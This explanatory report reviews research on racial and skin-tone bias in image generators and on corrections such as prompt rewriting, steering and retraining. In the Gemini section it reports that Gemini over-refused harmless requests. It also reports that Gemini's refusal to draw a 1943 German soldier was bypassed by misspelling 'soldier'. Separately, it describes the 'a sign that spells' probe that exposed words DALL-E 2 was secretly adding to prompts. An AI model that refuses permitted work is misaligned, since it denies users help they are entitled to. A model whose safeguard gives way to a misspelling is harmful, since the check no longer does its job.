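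To test whether GPT Image's prompt rewriting changes the images, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. A vision-language model then described the images. Those made from the rewritten prompts contained more national clichés, such as kangaroos for Australia and pubs for the United Kingdom. Since each generator received both versions of every prompt, the rewriting must have caused the difference.

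This test covered only the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with a smaller follow-up on Switzerland. Adding "sombrero" to a Mexican prompt probably produces more sombreros, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not measure skin tone, so the study can't show whether rewriting prompts makes people lighter or darker.

Rewriting can also add racial variety. In one of the study's examples, DALL-E 3 rewrote "a family" as a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children of other backgrounds. No family member was described as Latino. Companies can deliberately add such variety to offset a generator's usual lack of it, so rewriting may reduce one bias while adding another.

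### Stereotypes that appear without rewriting

Prompt rewriting accounts for only some of the clichés. In the three commercial systems, 33 to 46 percent of the details that distinguished a country's images also distinguished its rewritten prompts. The image network may have added the rest, although the model that described the images could have missed or overemphasized some details.

*OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested three open generators without a rewriting step, using 2,000 images of "a Mexican person" from each. CLIP detected sombreros in 57 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 2, 18 percent from Stable Diffusion 3 and 59 percent from FLUX.1. CLIP may count other hats as sombreros, but the difference between models suggests that a newer design or different training can reduce the stereotype.

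The researchers also examined how such features develop as a generator turns noise into an image. In FLUX.1, features such as beards, traditional clothes and sombreros began to appear at the first step, and the features they tracked changed little after step 20. This suggests that the image network connects the nationality with a costume from the start of generation.

The researchers propose that stereotypes are worse for countries with less presence on the internet. Their stereotype scores were highest for Iran, with about 78 million internet users, lower for Mexico, with 97 million, and lowest for India, with 881 million. Three countries are too few to support this, especially because the researchers tested different features for each one.

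### How amplification is calculated

A model amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than whatever the researchers compare it with. The basic calculation is a subtraction:

amplification = share in the model's output − share in the comparison data

If 80 percent of the people in the training images and 90 percent of those in the generated images are white, the amplification is 10 percentage points. For captions, the LIC measure subtracts classifier scores instead of shares. Garcia and colleagues used it on two captioning systems trained on Google Conceptual Captions. For skin tone, ClipCap scored 6.2 points above the original captions and OFA 2.4 points below them. The classifier's scores for the systems' captions typically varied by 5 to 6 points between training runs, so neither difference is strong evidence that the system changed the bias.

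The result also depends on the comparison. Dehdashtian and colleagues compare generated images with real life and count only an excess:

stereotype score = share of images with the feature − share of real people with it, or 0 if that is negative

The published score for sombreros in FLUX.1's Mexican images is 58.6 − 50 = 8.6 points. Subtracting 50 assumes that half of all Mexicans wear a sombrero, which is far too high. A still generous baseline of 1 percent would give a score of 57.6 points, so the published figure makes a strong stereotype look mild.

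Training data can be a better comparison if the question is what the model itself added. But a simple subtraction can then show amplification that comes only from a difference in wording. Suppose a generator's training set has 800 images of white people and 200 of Black people. The captions mention race for 8 of the white people and 150 of the Black people:

| Caption | White people | Black people | White share |
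|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions race | 8 | 150 | 5% |
| Doesn't mention race | 792 | 50 | 94% |
| All captions | 800 | 200 | 80% |

When an auditor prompts for "a person" without mentioning race, a generator that copied its training data perfectly would match the second row and produce 94 percent white people. It would seem to amplify the bias by 14 points when compared with the whole training set, but would show no amplification when compared with the images whose captions also leave out race.

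The size of this effect depends on how often captions mention race. COCO captions mention it for only about half a percent of Black people, which would change the white share in this example by less than 0.1 percentage points. Web captions may differ more from audit prompts, because they often contain names, places and nationalities that also hint at race. The prompt "a doctor" is closer to a stock photo caption than to "Dr. María López opens a clinic in Oaxaca", so a fair comparison has to match prompts and captions on more than explicit racial terms.

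A matched comparison helps locate the cause of a bias, but it doesn't make the results fairer. In the example, the generator adds no bias of its own, but a user who asks for a person still gets an image of a white person 94 percent of the time.

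## Which corrections have been tried, and how well do they work?

There are four main ways to correct an image generator: name a skin tone in the prompt, have the system add to or rewrite the prompt, steer the network while it makes the picture, or retrain it on different data. Each has had some success, but none is reliable. Three open generators rendered the requested skin tone in only about six out of ten images, and retraining one of them on a new skin-tone dataset raised its rate by less than four percentage points. Rewriting prompts reduced stereotypes more, but it often removed cultural detail.

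### Asking for a skin tone

One correction is to name the desired skin tone in the prompt. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) tested how often this works with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Large Turbo (SD3) and FLUX.1-dev. Each prompt named one of six tones (pale, light, medium, tan, brown or dark) and described other details such as hairstyle, clothing, lighting and background. Each generator made 200 images per tone, and annotators judged the skin tone in each image.

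The last column of the table gives the average squared number of steps between the requested and rendered tones, so large misses count heavily. The last row shows SDXL after extra training.

| Generator | Requested tone rendered | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 61.1% | 0.60 |
| SD3 | 57.5% | 1.00 |
| FLUX | 56.1% | 1.12 |
| SDXL, retrained on TrueSkin | 64.8% | 0.48 |

The generators beat the 16.7 percent success rate expected from picking tones at random, so they do respond to the requested tone. SDXL did poorly on dark skin, SD3 mixed up the middle tones, and FLUX did worst on the lighter ones.

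Other words in the prompt also affected skin tone. When a prompt for FLUX mentioned braided hair, the skin tended to come out darker, even if the prompt said "pale". Mentioning snow or night had the opposite effect. FLUX produced pale skin in only 49 of the 200 images that were supposed to show it, but in 33 of 40 images whose prompts mentioned snow or night. If those 40 are among the 200, FLUX succeeded in 10 percent of the rest. Moonlight can make any skin look paler, so part of this difference may come from how the annotators judged skin tone.

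In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) report even more failures. They tested nine generators and used classifiers to check whether the person in each image matched the prompt. On average, 66.8 percent of images had the wrong skin tone and 2.9 percent the wrong gender. DALL-E 3 had the lowest skin-tone error, at 48.6 percent.

Skin tone is a harder test than gender partly because it had five categories instead of two, so random choices would be wrong 80 percent of the time rather than 50 percent. The bigger problem is that the example prompts, such as "a black CEO" and "an Asian firefighter", name a race, and Jin and colleagues don't explain which tones they counted as correct for each race. An Asian firefighter with light-brown skin could be what the user wanted and still count as an error. Lu's figures are therefore a better guide to what happens when someone asks for a particular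 tone.

Prompts that specify a race can fail too, especially when they conflict with a strong stereotype. In *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024) asked three generators for a "monk who is black". Stable Diffusion showed an Asian monk in all 50 images. DALL-E 3 produced 3 Black monks out of 53, and Adobe Firefly produced 26 out of 52.

Across 16 prompts, images matched the request better when the added word came first, as in "black monk". Stable Diffusion's average deviation fell from 0.65 to 0.26, where 0 is a perfect match. Changing the word order is easy, but it only helps people who already know what they want to see and think to ask for it.

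### When the system adds the words

In July 2022, OpenAI began adding such words for its users. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company said users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. It gave no starting figure, so that could mean a rise from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent.

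The announcement didn't explain the technique, but users soon worked it out by entering an unfinished prompt. Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, describe how the technologist Andy Baio typed only "a sign that spells". DALL-E 2 returned people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". If the system had added a word to the end of the prompt, the generator would have treated it as the text of the sign.

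New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that a spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". The words reported from the sign experiments did not include "Latino" or "Hispanic", but there were too few examples to show that the system never added them.

Offert and Phan object that OpenAI changed the user's request and left the model as it was. In the New Scientist article, Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford similarly called the change a sticking plaster. They are right that the generator's default returns whenever the added words are missing. But a user who sees a more varied set of firefighters still benefits, and Offert and Phan acknowledge that the images visibly improved. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because users can't correct an addition they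 don't know about.

Google's attempt to correct bias failed publicly in February 2024, three weeks after it launched image generation in its Gemini app. When a user asked for a German soldier in 1943, Gemini refused at first but complied after the user misspelled "soldier", according to Bangkok Post's *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* reported that the results appeared to show Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Other users got images of the United States' Founding Fathers as people of color. Google then suspended Gemini's generation of all images of people.

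In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, blamed two faults. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without accounting for prompts where a range makes no sense, and the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. The first fault led Gemini to vary the people it showed in German army uniforms, as it would for "someone walking a dog." Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning involved adding words to prompts.

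The newer OpenAI and Google models that Balestri audited show little sign of these corrections. The software classified nearly everyone in their images as white, although the prompts were the kind that OpenAI's 2022 change was meant to handle. We don't know whether the companies dropped their corrections, weakened them or never applied them to those models.

In *Distorções de realidade e necessidade de encaixar-se no politicamente correto* (2025), Silva and Barbosa describe a possible overcorrection in Brazil. An image tool turned a photograph of a statue into a drawing and changed the name on it from "Manoel Preto" to "Manoel Pardo". *Preto* means "black", but here it was the man's surname. Silva and Barbosa believe the tool was avoiding a word it treated as racist. However, this is a single example, and image generators often misspell text.

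### Rewriting the whole prompt

A language model can also rewrite a prompt to avoid stereotypes, which allows larger changes than adding a word or two. Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* by having GPT-4o rewrite 100 prompts for DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core. For example, GPT-4o changed "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" to a request for a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed Bangladeshi person in a city.

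To score the images, the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the clothing or skin tone reinforced a negative stereotype. The stereotype index is the share of questions answered "yes":

stereotype index = number of stereotypes found / number of questions

| Type of prompt | Original | Rewritten | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupation | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
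| Adjective | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

On the 12 questions for nationalities, the average number of stereotypes fell from about four to fewer than two. Stereotypes about clothing, lifestyle and objects declined substantially.

GPT-4o both wrote the new prompts and scored the results, so it could have scored images from its own prompts too favorably. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 90 image sets and agreed with about 88 percent of its judgments. They agreed about as often for original prompts as for rewritten ones, so favorable scoring probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

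However, the index can improve considerably without changing who appears. After rewriting, "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, but now on a concert stage. Dietitians were still all women. Many of the more diverse images showed a group instead of one person, which isn't much use to someone who needs a portrait.

The rewritten prompts also made images more generic. Bangladeshi people now appeared in offices and in front of skylines, with fewer signs of Bangladesh. The 17 people Barve and colleagues interviewed wanted diversity but often thought the stereotyped images fit the prompt better. That judgment partly reflects what people are used to seeing, so it's a poor reason to keep the stereotypes, but losing the signs of Bangladesh is also a problem.

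Having a language model rewrite prompts can reduce stereotyping or increase it, depending on the instructions the model is given. The 2026 study of prompt revision found that rewriting can add sombreros to prompts about Mexican subjects.

### Steering the picture as it forms

Instead of changing the user's words, researchers can intervene while the generator removes noise from an image. The best-known method is Fair Diffusion, from *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (2023). It works on an already trained generator:

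1. **Recognize the concept.** The system checks the prompt against a table of concepts with a known bias, such as an occupation.
2. **Look up the instructions.** The table supplies one or more short texts for that concept. For "firefighter", they might be "dark skin" and "light skin".
3. **Encode them.** The generator's text encoder turns each instruction into numbers, as it does with the prompt.
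4. **Steer each step.** The system uses the instructions to adjust the network's noise prediction, which pushes the image toward or away from each one.
5. **Vary the direction.** To get a mix of people, the operator can favor different instructions in different images.

In simplified form, with two instructions:

steered prediction = prediction for the prompt + s₁ × (effect of instruction 1) + s₂ × (effect of instruction 2)

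The numbers s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each push, and a negative number reverses its direction. A push toward dark skin has no visible effect if it is too weak, and can spoil the image or override other parts of the prompt if it is too strong.

Anyone running the generator can inspect and edit the table, unlike OpenAI's hidden words. But the table only covers concepts that someone has thought to list. A table of occupations would not have helped Renata Souza, whose prompt mentioned a favela.

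Recent successors try to avoid the table or steer more precisely. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) steer image generation away from regions of the generator's internal image space that correspond to biased concepts. Two people inspected 1,200 images of nurses, firefighters and CEOs for gender, ethnicity and age. The researchers, who work in Porto Alegre, Brazil, report more diverse images with little loss of quality and almost no extra computation.

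*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the encoded prompt, broadly at first and then more finely, using feedback from CLIP as the image develops. The paper reports fairer results on Stable Diffusion than earlier methods that also need no retraining, with competitive image quality. Relying on CLIP is a weakness for Latinos in particular, because the original CLIP often misclassified Latina women as Asian, and such feedback could push a generator toward the wrong appearance.

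*EquiSteer* (2026) instead changes the layers where the image network uses the words of the prompt. Its review of earlier work lists Fair Diffusion among methods that require retraining, but Fair Diffusion steers an already trained generator without retraining it.

Kim and colleagues illustrate their method on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022. Neither their results nor those of Kupssinskü and colleagues show how well steering would work on the models that most people now use. Steering also requires access to the generator's internal calculations, so a company could add it to its commercial service, but ordinary users couldn't. Both teams measured race or ethnicity, not skin tone, so a method could succeed on their tests while making every Black person light-skinned.

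### Retraining on different data

Retraining should in principle fix the cause of the bias, because it changes what the network has learned. To retrain SDXL, Lu built a dataset of 7,299 images. Six annotators sorted them into the six skin tones, and Lu kept only images on which at least four agreed. Lu then briefly trained SDXL on them by adjusting a small set of added parameters.

The share of images with the requested tone rose from 61.1 to 64.8 percent (733 to 777 of 1,200). If the two sets of images are independent, this increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The average squared error also fell by a fifth, so the improvement is more likely to be real, though it is modest.

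The dataset may be part of the reason. About three quarters of its images came from FLUX, including all but 138 of the 1,701 that show dark skin, so SDXL was learning to depict dark skin mainly from images made by another generator. The dataset also had nearly three times as many images of dark skin as of pale skin. A larger collection of real photographs might have worked better, but collecting one is expensive. *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (2025) warns that updating a generator's parameters can also make it forget other things it had learned.

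Retraining for another purpose can make skin tones less diverse. Jin and colleagues scored nine image generators on how evenly they spread people over five skin-tone groups, from 0 for equal shares to 1 for everyone in the same group. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 scored about 0.50. Two versions of RealisticVision, which its developer had trained further on a small set of realistic photographs, scored about 0.80. Openjourney, another retrained model, had the best score, 0.435, so the choice of training images probably matters more than retraining itself.

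### What should a correction aim for?

A correction can work as designed and still produce the wrong result. *FairGen* (2025) presents a steering method that can maintain any chosen mix of people, but explicitly leaves open which mix is fair. The three main candidates are equal shares for every group, the shares in a real population, and whatever mix suits the user's request.

Equal shares are simple, don't require population data, and avoid treating past exclusion as a standard. Mucher and colleagues point out that only 5 percent of US lawyers are Black, and imagine a third grader who repeatedly asks an image generator for a lawyer and sees only white men. A generator that matched the real share would show her a Black lawyer in about one of every 20 pictures, while one that used equal shares would probably show her one within the first few.

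The difficulty is that equal shares depend on how someone draws the groups. Jin and colleagues used five groups of two Monk tones each, so their ideal generator would show as many people with the two darkest tones as with the two lightest. Suppose that a country's population, from lightest to darkest, is 30, 40, 20, 8 and 2 percent. A generator that reproduced it perfectly would score:

(0.10 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.12 + 0.18) / 1.6 ≈ 0.38

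The score of 1.6 is the highest possible total. Jin and colleagues consider a score below 0.2 fair, so this generator's accuracy would lead them to call it biased.

A population benchmark avoids that result, and anyone can check it against published figures, but someone has to choose the population. Shin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "pastor". The target for women would be 50 percent under equal shares, 49.6 percent based on the general population, and about 20 percent based on actual pastors. For race, even equal shares and general-population shares would differ widely. OpenAI chose the world's population in 2022, which is defensible for a product with users everywhere, although a Brazilian school might reasonably prefer Brazil's.

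Raghavan argues that images should fit the user's context. A prompt for football players should produce a range of people, while "a Black teacher in a classroom" or a historical scene should produce what it describes. This seems reasonable, and it would have prevented the images of the 1943 soldiers. But the system has to work out what the user means, which Gemini failed to do. The approach also doesn't define what the range should be when the prompt is open. Gemini's product lead said that such images should reflect the company's global user base, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. That is another population benchmark, and it leaves out people who don't use Google's products.

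The most workable approach is probably to use context to decide whether images should show a range of skin tones, then set that range by matching a stated population or giving each skin tone an equal share. Companies would then have to publish their choice so users could disagree with it.

In the United States, fixed targets also face a legal objection. Mucher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional" in its 2023 decision on Harvard's admissions. They add that if a public body, such as a school district, required an AI company to meet demographic targets, it could be forcing the company to express a message. Courts allow such compelled speech only when the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

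The objection is strongest against government mandates. The Harvard case concerned university admissions, where accepting one applicant can mean rejecting another, but nobody loses a place when a generator draws a different face. The compelled-speech argument also doesn't prevent a company from choosing a target for its own product. Mucher and colleagues conclude that public bodies face less legal risk if they measure and disclose what a generator produces without requiring a particular mix. They think such audits are arguably allowed under current law, but none of the cases they discuss involves an image generator.

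### Tests on Latinos and on captions

Few of these corrections have separate results for Latinos. Shin and colleagues added "Hispanic" to two prompts. Adding it to "person in East Asia" changed the people shown by Stable Diffusion and Firefly. It made no clear difference with DALL-E 3, where many images were too ambiguous to label. Adding it to "Lunar New Year" changed the results of all three models. The researchers judged ethnicity by eye, which is unreliable for Latinos.

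AlDahoul and colleagues achieved the clearest improvement for Latinos by retraining SDXL, which made Latino faces more varied. They didn't test whether Latinos appear more often or in better settings. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the sexualization of the most affected groups of women but didn't close the gap. Barve and colleagues report only averages over 34 nationality prompts, and none of their 17 interview participants identified as Latino. Lu's dataset records skin tone but not ethnicity. None of these studies reports results for Afro-Latinos, so it's unclear whether a prompt for a "dark-skinned Colombian woman" would produce the right skin tone, the right nationality or both.

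All of these corrections apply to generators, and none of the tests measured whether captions became fairer across skin tones. The closest work is a classifier Lu trained to name the skin tone in a picture. It was right for 74 percent of test images from the TrueSkin dataset, compared with 40 to 49 percent for five open vision-language models. On an outside collection of medical photographs, its accuracy fell to 31 percent, although 79 percent of its answers were within one step of the correct tone. A captioning system could use such a classifier to describe everyone's skin tone, including light-skinned people's, but at that error rate it would often tell a blind user the wrong one.
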